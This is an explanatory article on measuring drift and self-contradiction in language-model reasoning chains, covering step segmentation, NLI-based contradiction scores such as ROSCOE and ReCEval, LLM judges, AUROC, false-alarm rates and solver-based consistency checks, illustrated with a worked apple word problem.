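# Drift in AI reasoning chains: measuring contradiction between steps, and whether variance across steps signals unreliability

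## What drift in a reasoning chain is, and how a measure of it is tested

A reasoning chain is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. Users can prompt a model to write one by showing it a few worked examples or adding "Let's think step by step". Developers have trained reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to write a long chain before answering without such a prompt. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes both kinds of reasoning with the same function, which takes a prompt and its context and returns the intermediate reasoning and the answer.

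The model writes its reasoning chain one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and the process repeats on the longer text. Nothing in this procedure forces later steps to agree with earlier ones. Drift is any departure of later steps from what earlier steps established, such as a contradiction or a dropped condition. A study at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, uses the term "reasoning drift". Drift is worth measuring because, if a score computed from the chain were high whenever the answer was wrong, users would know when to distrust an answer without knowing the right one.

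A small word problem shows why this is harder than it sounds. A shop has 48 apples, sells a quarter of them, buys 10 more and packs them all in bags of 2. How many bags does it fill? The shop sells 12 apples, which leaves 36. Buying 10 more brings the total to 46, which fills 23 bags. Suppose a model makes three attempts at this problem.

| | Chain A | Chain B | Chain C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | A quarter of 48 is 12. | A quarter of 48 is 14. | A quarter of 48 is 12. |
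| Step 2 | So 36 apples remain. | So 34 apples remain. | So 38 apples remain. |
| Step 3 | 38 + 10 = 48 apples. | 34 + 10 = 44 apples. | No, 48 − 12 = 36 remain. |
| Step 4 | 48 ÷ 2 = 24 bags. | 44 ÷ 2 = 22 bags. | 36 + 10 = 46 apples. |
| Step 5 | | | 46 ÷ 2 = 23 bags. |
| Answer | 24 (wrong) | 22 (wrong) | 23 (right) |

### Contradiction, variance within a chain, variation between chains

A contradiction is two or more steps that cannot all be true. Chain A contains one because 36 apples remain in step 2, but step 3 uses 38 in the sum. Chain B is wrong from its first line, but each later step follows from the 14, so no steps conflict. Checking the arithmetic would reveal the error in step 1, but comparing the steps with each other would not. Chain C contains the most explicit contradiction, yet it is the only chain with the right answer.

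To compute within-chain variance, a researcher scores every step of one chain, for instance by how uncertain the model was on average while writing that step, and measures how widely the scores spread. The content of the steps affects the variance only through these scores. If the model wrote "38" in chain A as confidently as it wrote everything else, the variance would stay near zero despite the contradiction.

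Measuring between-chain variation requires several attempts at the same question. The three chains above end in 24, 22 and 23, so no two agree, and a reader can see this from the answers alone. Variation can also be absent when the reasoning is wrong. A model that takes a quarter of 48 to be 14 on every attempt will answer 22 each time.

Attempts differ mainly because the software samples each token at random from the model's probabilities. Turning sampling off (temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token) does not fully remove the differences, so a single chain is still only one of many that could have been produced. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that computers round when they add, so the result can depend on the order of the additions, which on a graphics chip depends on what other requests share the batch. When two tokens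 are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the two texts may have little in common from that token on. The paper cites earlier work in which accuracy moved by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature 0.

All of these can be called "inconsistency", so they are easy to mix up. Evidence about one is not evidence about the others.

### Cutting a chain into steps

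Researchers usually have to divide a model's reasoning into steps themselves, and there is no agreed way to do it. *TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping chains early, lists the main options: dividing the text by token or sentence, dividing it by paragraph, using special markers emitted by the model or its entropy (a measure of how spread out its next-token probabilities are), and asking a model to divide the text. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), the vast majority of published work divides by paragraph, with a boundary at every blank line.

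Blank lines are only a rough guide to where one reasoning step ends and the next begins. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) sampled 200 blank lines from each of two datasets and had three language models vote on whether the line of thought changed there. It changed at 33.5% of the blank lines in one dataset and 28.0% in the other, compared with 2.5% and 1.0% at comparison points inside a paragraph. The line of thought therefore rarely changes mid-paragraph, but most blank lines don't mark a change either. In a typical case from *StepWiser* (2025), a single logical step is split into an explanation and its equation. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) points to the opposite problem, single lines that contain several steps. To address this, it has the model decide at each sentence end or line break whether a new step begins, without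 changing the text.

Most groups modify the simple rule instead. The rule in *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) cuts at blank lines, cuts long paragraphs again next to words such as "So", "Wait" and "Alternatively", and then merges any piece shorter than 12 words with the step before it. In the apple problem, this would merge chain A into a single step, because none of its lines reaches 12 words, and leave no steps to compare, though the rule seems reasonable for long chains. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a list of transition words with a 100-character minimum, and compares the resulting steps with GPT-5 Mini's division of 545 chains. The two agreed on 91.5% of steps, and nearly all the rest were too coarse, but this check only measures agreement with another model. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought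 Reasoning* (2026) adds a limit of 100 steps per chain, merging neighbouring steps to meet it.

These choices affect every number computed later. If every pair of steps is checked for contradictions, a chain of n steps requires n(n − 1)/2 checks, each of which can produce a false alarm. The same chain requires 21 checks when cut into 7 steps and 300 when cut into 25.

The number of steps in a chain depends on where the text is cut. Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, reran a published method that stops after each step, samples five short continuations and records how much their answers disagree. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the median chain had 7 steps when cut at blank lines and 25 when cut at every line break. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the medians were 2 and 8. Cochran's prompt asked for each step on its own line, and Mistral complied but left no blank lines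 between steps, so cutting at blank lines merged them. As a result, 14.0% of Mistral's problems on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, were dropped for having fewer than two usable steps, while two of the four models lost almost none. The remaining Mistral chains also looked smoother than they should have, because with only two or three measurements, disagreement has few chances to rise when it should fall. A cap of 8 steps distorted the longer chains. About half of Qwen's chains on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, had at least 8 steps, and in those with more than 8, the last "step" was everything left over.

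Changing how a chain is cut into steps can even reverse a result. In *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) scored each step by its average token entropy. From five chains per question, they picked the one whose scores varied most and the one whose scores varied least. On the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, with chains from a 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model cut at blank lines, the high-variance picks were right 52% of the time and the low-variance picks 33%. With cuts at words such as "But" and "Wait", the figures were 27% and 43%. Gwak and colleagues call their findings robust to the cut. For variance, that is fair with fixed windows of 2,048 tokens, where the high-variance pick was more accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark. With the word-based cut, it was more accurate in four, tied in two and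 less accurate in three. AIME has only 30 questions, so a gap of 16 points is about five questions and may be noise, but the gaps in the expected direction deserve some of the same suspicion.

The same paper has a second measure, a count of jumps between neighbouring steps that lie more than three standard deviations from the average jump. With 2,048-token windows, picking the chain with the most such jumps gave the same accuracy as picking the one with the fewest in all nine combinations, so the measure no longer distinguished chains. The chains were probably too short to contain such a jump. Among n numbers, none can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from their mean, so a chain needs at least 11 jumps, and therefore 12 steps, before one can exceed three standard deviations. At 2,048 tokens per step, that takes over 22,000 tokens.

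### Wrong facts and wrong reasoning

Much of this literature is framed as work on hallucination, a term that covers two largely unrelated failures. One is factual error, as when a model gives the wrong year for a treaty. The other is faulty reasoning from correct facts, as when a model finds 36 apples and then packs 38.

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluGuard*, call these data-driven and reasoning-driven hallucinations. They attribute 98.1% of 1,985 wrong generations on MATH-500 to reasoning. On Natural, a benchmark of instruction-following tasks, reasoning accounts for 88.9% of 3,499 errors and factual inaccuracy for the other 11.1%. The printed MATH-500 counts, 1,946 reasoning errors and 19 factual ones, add up to 1,965 rather than 1,985. If 19 is a misprint for 39, the total is correct and the percentages nearly are. Zeng and colleagues don't describe alongside the counts how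 they sorted the errors, which must have been difficult for long answers. Still, moderate mislabelling would not change the finding that most of the MATH-500 errors came from reasoning.

Other authors use "hallucination" just as broadly. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, introduce hallucinations as invented facts, then raise the concern that a single logical error can derail a solution. The definition in the survey by Wang and colleagues covers any plausible response that is inconsistent with the input, the context or the facts, which would include chain A. So a paper that reports "hallucination detection" on a mathematics benchmark has mostly shown that its score detects bad reasoning, which doesn't establish whether the score would also flag an invented citation.

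### What a measure has to predict

Researchers can test a drift score against either the correctness of the final answer or the location of the first error, meaning the earliest incorrect step. Correctness is easier to determine because a program can compare each chain's final answer with the answer key. Locating the first error takes more work because someone has to label the steps.

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, paid people to label the individual steps of a model's solutions. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems, with each step labelled positive, negative or neutral. To make the steps easy to separate, they first trained the model to write one per line. They favoured solutions that their current scoring model rated highly but that had the wrong answer. This made the labels more informative for training, but it also means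 that PRM800K is not a random sample of the model's mistakes. They used the labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. The score for a whole solution is the product of these probabilities, so it depends on how many steps the solution is divided into. If every step gets 0.98, a solution in 7 steps scores 0.87 and one in 25 steps scores 0.60.

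*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the dataset made for testing, with 3,400 solutions from twelve open models. Experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution, or recorded that there was none. Three experts had to agree, with up to five consulted, and about 30% of solutions were dropped because three never agreed. The solutions' own blank lines split them into steps too unevenly, so a large Qwen model divided them again, changing the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases.

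Checking stops at the first error because the steps after it can be hard to judge. In Chain B, "34 apples remain" follows from "a quarter of 48 is 14". The subtraction is right but the statement about the apples is false, so it is unclear whether the step counts as correct. Zheng and colleagues make the same argument, and Lightman and colleagues supervised their reward model only up to the first mistake.

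A solution can reach the right final answer and still contain a wrong step. Among solutions with right answers, the ProcessBench experts found a wrong step in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, and, on two sets of olympiad-level problems, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A right answer on hard mathematics is therefore weak evidence of a sound chain, at least for the models of 2024. Those solutions were short, averaging between 5 and 9 steps, whereas the chains from one small reasoning model in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* averaged 62. A long chain has far more room for errors that the model later repairs, as in chain C.

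To avoid the cost of experts, researchers usually label steps automatically. They sample several continuations, called rollouts, from a given step and use the share that reach the right answer to estimate whether the step is correct. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) says these labels are noisy and take a lot of computation. Chain C shows one source of the noise. If the model usually notices the 38 and fixes it, most rollouts from that step will end at 23, and the false statement will get a high score.

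### Scoring the predictions

ProcessBench uses its own F1 score to measure how well a method finds the first error in a solution. The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, which are how often the method identifies the right step in solutions with an error and how often it reports no error in solutions without one. A method that never reports an error gets 100% on the solutions without errors and 0% on the others, so its F1 is 0. Researchers still use this score. For example, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports it for a new process reward model.

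For the final answer, the common metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the share of all pairs of one wrong chain and one right chain in which the wrong chain has the higher score, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, chance gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that right chains tend to score higher than wrong ones.

A fourth chain for the apple problem, D, has no slips and ends at 23. If each chain's score is its number of contradictions, A and C score 1, and B and D score 0. There are four pairs.

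- A against C is a tie, worth ½.
- A against D is a win, worth 1.
- B against C is a loss, worth 0.
- B against D is a tie, worth ½.

The total is 2 out of 4, an AUROC of 0.5. The method found every contradiction without error but predicted wrong answers no better than chance. If the target changes from "wrong answer" to "contains a wrong step", while the chains and scores stay the same, chain C joins A and B, and only D has no wrong step. The three pairs then give two wins and a tie, which is 2.5 out of 3, an AUROC of 0.83.

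Measures that give only a yes or a no tend to have lower AUROCs, because every pair of chains with equal flags counts as a tie. For such a flag, AUROC equals ½ + (h − f)/2, where h is the share of wrong chains flagged and f is the share of right chains flagged. In Cochran's run of Qwen on MATH-500, a flag for whether disagreement among sampled answers ever rose from one step to the next had an AUROC of 0.541. Counting the rises gave 0.660, and the disagreement at the last step alone gave 0.772. The last figure was that high partly because Cochran graded the majority answer among the same five samples that supplied the disagreement score. Grading the chain's own answer instead lowered it to 0.698 and left the other two figures unchanged.

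### What each kind of measure needs

Measures of drift also differ in what a user must have in hand to compute them, and this often decides which one is feasible.

| Computed from | What the user needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The written chain, plus a classifier, a logic solver or a second model to compare steps | Number of contradictory pairs of steps |
| Token probabilities | The model's probabilities at each token | Variance of average entropy over the steps |
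| Hidden states | The vectors of internal activations, which in practice means access to the model's weights | Distance between the vectors of neighbouring steps |
| Repeated samples | Several chains, or many short continuations, for each question | Share of attempts that disagree on the answer |

Only text-based measures work on a chain copied from a chat window. Repeated sampling doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it can use many tokens. Cochran puts forty full chains at about 12,000 tokens per question, and the method that samples short continuations at about 1,500. The short-continuation method falls into more than one category, because it follows a single chain from step to step and measures disagreement between samples at each step.

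## Scoring contradictions between written steps

A direct way to look for drift is to check whether any two steps in a chain conflict. Most automatic versions of this check use natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. An NLI model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns a probability for each of the three relations.

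### From steps to one number

Scoring first requires turning each step into a claim that makes sense alone. In chain A of the apple problem, step 2 states that 36 apples remain. Step 3 is only a sum, "38 + 10 = 48 apples", and doesn't explicitly deny that 36 remain, so an NLI model might well label the two steps neutral. The contradiction becomes visible once the claim extracted from step 3 includes the assumption behind the sum, that 38 apples remained after the sale.

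The NLI model then scores pairs of claims. The order of a pair matters for entailment, since "a red apple fell" entails "an apple fell" but not the reverse. A contradiction holds in both directions, but the model's probability for it can still change when the sentences swap places. A researcher therefore has to fix one order or run both, which doubles the work. The contradiction probabilities go into a matrix with one cell per pair. For chain A it might look like this (the values are invented):

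| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | 0.02 | | |
| Step 3 | 0.02 | 0.95 | |
| Step 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The last stage reduces the matrix to one score, such as the maximum (0.95 here), the mean (0.175), or the number of pairs above 0.5 (1). The choice of score matters more in long chains. In a chain of 30 steps with 435 pairs, one pair at 0.95 and the rest at 0.02 give a mean of 0.022, compared with 0.020 for a chain with no contradiction. The maximum is still 0.95, but a single NLI error is enough to produce a value that high. The count needs a threshold, and every false alarm increases the count.

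Chain B, which is wrong but consistent, gets a low score on all three. Chain C, which is right, gets as high a maximum as chain A, and counting conflicting pairs makes it look worse than chain A. Its abandoned 38 conflicts with step 3 and with step 4, which uses the 36, so chain C has two conflicting pairs and chain A has one. Across the four chains, including the clean chain D, the pair count has an AUROC of 0.375, below the 0.5 from counting each contradiction once. This will also happen in longer chains, because a mistake that the model corrects early conflicts with every later step that uses the corrected value.

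Some papers fill a similar matrix without measuring contradiction. In *Chasing Consistency*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) run an NLI model over all pairs of steps, but each cell holds the entropy of the three probabilities, which is high when the model is undecided. A pair scored 98% contradiction and 1% for each other relation has an entropy of 0.16 bits. A pair scored 98% entailment has the same entropy, so the matrix can't distinguish the two. Their final score is the difference between this matrix and the same matrix for a human-written chain, and someone checking a new answer doesn't have that chain. They test for contradiction separately, and only between the last step and the conclusion. They use a dedicated NLI model for that test because, they write, entailment judgements from large language models are often unstable.

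### ROSCOE and ReCEval

The standard contradiction score comes from Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, a suite of metrics for reasoning chains developed at Meta AI. For a chain with steps h₁ to h_N, it is

1 − max p(hᵢ, hⱼ), taken over all i from 2 to N and all j < i,

where p is the NLI model's probability of contradiction. A score of 1 means that no pair looks contradictory. The suite calls this score "Self-Consistency", which is unfortunate, because most of the field uses that name for a majority vote over repeated chains. (RACE, a hallucination detector, also compares repeated chains, so it measures something else again.) A companion score applies the same formula to each step and each sentence of the problem.

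*ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) added the extraction stage. It splits each step into small claims, using a tool that finds who did what to whom, and labels each claim as a premise or a conclusion. It compares each step's conclusion with the problem's sentences and all earlier conclusions, and scores the step as 1 minus the highest contradiction probability. The chain's score is its lowest step score, which equals 1 minus the highest contradiction probability in the whole chain. This is ROSCOE's formula, with conclusions in place of whole steps and the problem's sentences added to the comparison. Both papers use an NLI model from the same source.

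Both groups report their tests as Somers' D, a rank correlation that equals 2 × AUROC − 1 when predicting whether an error is present. Prasad and colleagues took correct chains from Entailment Bank, a dataset of written deductions, and negated one intermediate inference in each. Their contradiction score detected these errors with a D of 0.90, or an AUROC of 0.95. D was 0.83 without the extraction stage and 0.96 with ideal claims taken from the dataset's annotations. For the same score, D was only 0.14 on inserted hallucinations and 0.16 on swapped steps. The low result on hallucinations makes sense, since an invented statement usually contradicts nothing before it.

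Errors that models make on their own are much harder to find than planted ones. On GSM8K chains with human error labels, the correlation with logical errors was 0.25 for ReCEval's correctness metrics and 0.22 for ROSCOE's logic metrics, equivalent to AUROCs of about 0.63 and 0.61. Each figure is the best result within a group of metrics, so the contradiction score alone did no better. Part of the drop probably comes from the labels, because annotators also marked a step as illogical when it drew a conclusion without enough support, even if it contradicted nothing. Arithmetic is another likely cause. On planted errors, the best correlation for ROSCOE's logic metrics was 0.92 on Entailment Bank but 0.33 on the competition problems in MATH. Golovneva and colleagues suggest that shuffled numbers and changed operations are hard to detect with a metric built on a language model.

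Golovneva and colleagues also found that a threshold chosen on one dataset doesn't work on another. In their example, a cutoff of about 0.95 that picks out repeated steps on Entailment Bank would mark almost every chain in a commonsense dataset, including the unaltered ones. That score measures similarity to the problem text, but they report the same pattern across the suite. A 0.5 cutoff for counting contradictions will therefore probably need to be recalibrated for each new kind of problem.

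Prasad and colleagues also used the scores to choose among reasoning chains. They sampled 20 chains per GSM8K question from a small model and kept the one with the best scores. Accuracy was 17.3% with a single chain generated without sampling, 19.0% with selection using ROSCOE's logic metrics, and 19.6% with selection using ReCEval's correctness metrics. The comparison doesn't include a majority vote over the same 20 answers, which is the obvious alternative.

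### False alarms grow with the number of pairs

Suppose a good NLI model wrongly labels 1% of pairs that don't contradict each other as contradictions. A sound chain of 30 steps has 435 pairs of steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of no false alarms is 0.99⁴³⁵, or about 1.3%. So about 99% of sound chains get at least one false alarm, and the average is 4.35 per chain.

| | All pairs | Neighbouring steps only |
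|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in a 30-step chain | 435 | 29 |
| Expected false alarms | 4.35 | 0.29 |
| Sound chains with at least one flag | 99% | 25% |

Under these conditions, flagging a chain whenever any of its pairs is flagged is barely better than chance. Even if this caught every chain with a real contradiction, its AUROC would be at most 0.51, by the formula for flags in the previous section. Counting the flagged pairs works slightly better, with an AUROC of about 0.63 if one real contradiction is always caught on top of an average of 4.35 false ones. To falsely flag only 5% of chains, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 8,500 pairs.

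The independence assumption overstates how many sound chains would be flagged. If the NLI model handles the wording of one step badly, that step will probably produce false alarms against many others, so the flags will cluster in fewer chains. If they always came in groups of ten, for example, about 35% of sound chains would get a flag instead of 99%. The average would still be 4.35 false alarms per chain, since it doesn't depend on independence. Chains of 62 steps, the average for the small reasoning model in the previous section, would have about 19 false alarms each.

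Checking only neighbouring steps solves most of this problem, but it misses contradictions between distant steps, such as a count of 36 apples in step 2 that becomes 38 in step 20. In ReCEval, Prasad and colleagues found that the correlation for negated inferences fell from 0.90 to 0.79 when they compared each step with only the one before it, and to 0.84 when they used the two before it. The loss could be much larger in a long chain, where an early result can come back dozens of steps later.

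A compromise is to compare only steps about the same quantity or object, which removes most pairs but keeps the distant ones that matter. This requires a reliable way to tell when two steps are about the same thing. Any method that compares two steps at a time will still miss statements that conflict only when three or more are taken together.

### Language models as judges

A general language model can replace the NLI model. It can read the whole chain at once, which gives it context that an isolated pair of steps lacks, and one request can cover every step. Prasad and colleagues tried GPT-3.5 on 50 chains with planted errors. The correlation for negations was 0.91, against 0.88 with the NLI model. They label this a test of the contradiction score, but it is probably a test of their combined correctness metrics, because the hallucination figures beside it (0.86 and 0.89) are far above the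 0.14 they report for the contradiction score elsewhere.

What a judge counts as a contradiction depends on its prompt, and prompts differ a lot. The checker in *From Chaos to Order* (2025) looks for "logical contradictions between steps" and five other types of error, with little further definition. *LogicTrack* (2026) has a prompt for deciding whether an assumption in a step conflicts with its context. In one of the prompt's examples, the context is that a dog is round and a cat is green, and the assumption is that "we don't know if cat is round". The prompt labels the assumption inconsistent because it introduces information not grounded in the context, but the assumption is true given that context. A judge that follows this example will report new information as a conflict, even when nothing contradicts the context.

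*Beyond Correctness* (2026) has a much stricter definition of contradiction. The judge must locate two specific passages that cannot both be true of the same object under the same conditions. Passages that the model has withdrawn or offered as alternatives do not count. One example is a derivation that obtains x = 3, verifies it and then gives x = 5 as the answer. The definition applies to the final responses of models that handle images and text, but it could also be used on a reasoning chain.

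The prompt in *AbductionBench* (2026) does apply to chains. The judge receives the whole numbered list of steps and marks each step that a later one contradicts, unless the chain acknowledges the conflict. It counts an acknowledged mistake followed by a change of direction separately, as backtracking. On the apple problem, this gives chain A one unresolved contradiction and chain C none, because step 3 of chain C acknowledges the conflict by opening with "No". The AUROC over the four chains rises to 0.75. It is below 1 only because chain B, which is wrong, ties with the two right chains.

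All of this assumes that the judge can detect contradictions. *PRMBench* (2025) supplies test material by prompting a model to rewrite a reasoning process so that a step conflicts with other steps, which provides a known error to find. But planted errors may be easier to detect than natural ones, as the drop from 0.90 to at most 0.25 in ReCEval suggests. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) put a contradictory premise before or after a chain of other premises and tested whether sixteen open-weight models would notice it. They often did not, and most of the failures were wrong answers rather than cut-off outputs. The figures for individual models are rough, since each model had 20 trials per placement. The models were also solving a problem rather than checking someone else's solution, so this is only indirect evidence about judges.

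Changing the judge can also change the result. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a Gemini model and GPT-5.1 each labelled what happened to the errors in DeepSeek-R1's chains on AIME problems. They labelled nearly the same share of errors as unused, 89.3% and 89.7% respectively, but differed on the two smaller categories. Gemini labelled 3.7% of errors "neglected" and 7.0% "faithful", while GPT-5.1 labelled 9.2% "neglected" and 1.1% "faithful".

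### How often models contradict themselves

For *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection*, Liu, Sanyal and colleagues (2023) counted contradictions by hand. Their questions ask who a pronoun refers to, as in "The cleaner got mad at the farmer because she brought lots of dirt". One model's reasoning about this sentence starts with the claim that the farmer brought the dirt and ends with the conclusion that "she" is the cleaner. People find such questions very easy, so the mistakes are easy to recognise.

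On 50 questions from the WinoBias dataset, without worked examples in the prompt, the rate of "self-contradictory" reasoning was 28% for GPT-3.5, 48% for Mistral 7B and 10% for Claude 3 Opus. These rates include reasoning in which two steps contradict each other, but they also include two cases that are not contradictions between steps: correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer, and reasoning with a wrong step followed by a right answer.

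Contradictions between steps were rare in a larger sample of 1,412 WinoBias answers from GPT-3.5 and Mistral. The published shares imply about 36 cases, or 2.5%. Mistral produced 34 of them on sentences that run against social stereotypes, and GPT-3.5 produced one in 706 answers. Liu and colleagues also give shares for a second dataset, WinoGrande, but there is probably a copying error. The rows for the two models are identical, and no whole number of cases out of the printed totals of 90 and 117 gives the printed share of 1.6%.

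Another problem with using these numbers for reasoning chains is that, in the main results, the models gave their answer first and then wrote reasoning to justify it. Liu and colleagues say that the pattern was similar when the reasoning came first.

The study also found a negative correlation between self-contradiction rates and accuracy across models, datasets and prompts (−0.63, p = 0.006), but no clear relationship for GPT-3.5 alone (p = 0.68). Because these correlations compare groups of answers, they don't establish that a contradictory chain is more likely to be wrong than a consistent one from the same model. The two rates also aren't independent, because two of the three types of self-contradiction are defined partly by whether the answer is correct, and wrong reasoning with a wrong answer counts only if its steps conflict.

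GPT-4 was poor at detecting contradictions between steps, with F1 scores between 0.03 and 0.28. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how many flagged cases are real) and recall (how many real cases get a flag). For self-contradiction in the broad sense, GPT-4 scored 0.52 on GPT-3.5's answers to the anti-stereotype sentences, and four computer science students averaged 0.67 on a sample of 150. GPT-4's lowest score for contradictions between steps, 0.031, was on a set of 353 answers with a single true case. That score means GPT-4 found the case but also flagged about 62 answers that had no such contradiction, nearly 18% of the set. False alarms are expected to outnumber correct detections when the event is this rare, and here they did so on answers only a few sentences long.

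All three of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and they wrote short explanations. For reasoning models, *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports contradiction counts before and after a training method called DASH, which aims to reduce overthinking. Accuracy rose by 3.1 points on the AIME 2024 contest and by 4.1 points on Minerva Math, an easier benchmark, but contradictions rose by 24% on AIME and fell by 13% on Minerva Math. The paper's explanation is that the raw count combines contradictions the model resolves with ones it doesn't. In right chains, the model mostly detects an inconsistency and resolves it, whereas in wrong ones it tends to notice an error, fail to diagnose it and silently move on. If that is right, a count that ignores what happens after a contradiction is unlikely to predict whether the answer is correct on hard problems.

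### Discourse structure

*Discourse Structure as an Interpretable Signal for Detecting Hallucinated Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (June 2026), a single-author preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, treats open conflict as a good sign. Its hypothesis is that sound reasoning keeps contrary evidence in view until the conclusion, while hallucinated reasoning drops it or explains it away. The paper represents an explanation as a tree of central and supporting statements joined by relations such as "evidence" and "contrast". In one example, a patient has chest pain after spicy food but also sweating and pain in the left arm. The bad explanation concludes that the patient has reflux and attributes the sweating to anxiety.

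The experiment can't support this idea, though it is plausible. The data are synthetic. GPT-5.5 wrote diagnostic explanations, and the author made hallucinated versions by altering sound ones, with changes that included deleting contrasts, removing evidence against the diagnosis and ending the comparison early. A classifier on the trees separated the two kinds with 82.5% accuracy, or 81% with the medical content masked. But the features that distinguish them are largely the ones the alterations had removed. Evidence statements had a frequency of 0.792 in the sound explanations and 0.148 in the altered ones. If those are shares of explanations, checking only for an evidence statement would be right about 82% of the time, as good as the classifier.

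The preprint also reports that in earlier versions of the dataset, accuracy with the content masked was about 50%, which is chance. The revised version removed words that gave away the label and added "controlled probabilistic structural correlations", so the structural signal appeared after the author added one to the data. The comparison with other hallucination detectors doesn't help much either, because their scores on the preprint's measure were estimated from published results rather than new runs. A fair test would use chains that models got wrong on their own.

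### Suppositions, cases and proofs by contradiction

Some sound reasoning contains deliberate contradictions. A model checking the apple problem might write: "Suppose the shop fills 24 bags. Then it has 48 apples. But it has 46. So it doesn't fill 24 bags." The second and third sentences conflict, and the argument depends on that conflict. Every proof by contradiction has this form. Case splits also produce conflicting statements, as when a proof first takes n to be even and then takes n to be odd. An NLI model that sees only "n is even" and "n is odd" should label the pair a contradiction, which is correct for the two sentences but doesn't indicate an error in the proof.

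Mathematical chains use such moves often, so these errors will be common and systematic. A single case split can produce many of them. If each of its two branches has five steps that depend on that branch's assumption, 25 pairs of steps across the branches could be wrongly flagged as contradictions.

The remedy is to record which assumptions each claim depends on. "It has 48 apples" depends on the supposition of 24 bags, whereas "it has 46" depends on nothing beyond the problem. When two claims conflict, what the conflict refutes is the combined set of their assumptions:

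- If the set is empty, the chain has contradicted itself.
- If the set contains a supposition that the chain goes on to reject, the conflict is part of a valid argument.
- If the set contains two rival cases, such as n even and n odd, the conflict only confirms that they exclude each other.
- If the chain keeps relying on a supposition after a conflict has refuted it, that is an error.

Some judge prompts already track assumptions in part. The checker in *From Chaos to Order* must examine each conditional branch or hypothesis individually, and the phrase "under the same conditions" in *Beyond Correctness* excludes conflicts between cases. It is less clear how much tracking assumptions would help. In *ReasoningFlow*, 10% of the unused errors were unused because the model rejected an underlying assumption, 40% because it tried a different strategy, and 33.3% because it explicitly corrected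 an earlier step. Tracking assumptions deals with the first group but does less for the other two, since a model that writes "38 apples remain" and later retracts it never presented the 38 as an assumption.

Assumptions are also difficult to track in ordinary prose. A formal proof marks where an assumption begins and ends, but a model may write "let's try 24" and never state that it has dropped that value. A person or another model then has to decide which steps the assumption covers. This can remove false contradictions, but a wrong decision can hide a real one.

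## Checking steps with logic solvers, and commitments dropped without contradiction

Suppose a chain states that Ann is taller than Ben, that Ben is taller than Cal, and that Cal is taller than Ann. Any two of these statements can be true together, but the three are jointly inconsistent. Even a perfect NLI model would miss the inconsistency if it only compared steps in pairs.

*Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (2024) has a similar example with three claims: the earth is flat, the earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies. ChatGPT rated the consistency of each pair. In one reply, ChatGPT 4 gave the first and third claims a middling 5, with the explanation that they "form a possible but not certain logical chain". These two claims are related but don't conflict, so a low score for them would be a false alarm in a chain that never mentioned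 a blue sky.

Comparing steps in threes would catch both examples, but a chain of 30 steps has 4,060 triples, and a conflict can involve any number of steps. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) includes among its methods giving a language model all the claims in a single request. This takes little compute but depends on the model detecting the conflict. A logic solver also checks the whole set at once, but it finds conflicts by calculation.

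### Testing whether all the steps can be true

Solver-based checks mostly follow the same procedure:

1. A language model translates a step into a formula.
2. A program adds the formula to a store, which holds the formulas from earlier steps.
3. The solver tests whether the store is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of values makes every formula true.
4. If the store is unsatisfiable, the program extracts a minimal unsatisfiable subset. This is a group of formulas that cannot all be true, but that becomes satisfiable without any one of them.

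Z3 is a common choice of solver, and it handles arithmetic as well as logic. If the translator represents heights as numbers, the example becomes a > b, b > c and c > a. The store is satisfiable after two steps (for example, with heights 3, 2 and 1) but not after the third. But if the translator writes Taller(Ann, Ben) and so on, Z3 finds all three statements consistent, because nothing in the store prevents "taller than" from forming a cycle. The translator would have to add that "taller than" is transitive and that nobody is taller than themselves.

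To find the minimal subset, the program can remove one formula at a time and test the rest. Suppose the store also contains "Ann is taller than Dee". The store is still unsatisfiable without that formula, so the program discards it. Removing any of the other three makes the store satisfiable, so the program keeps them. These three formulas come from the steps that together produce the contradiction. A store can contain several such subsets, and this procedure finds only one.

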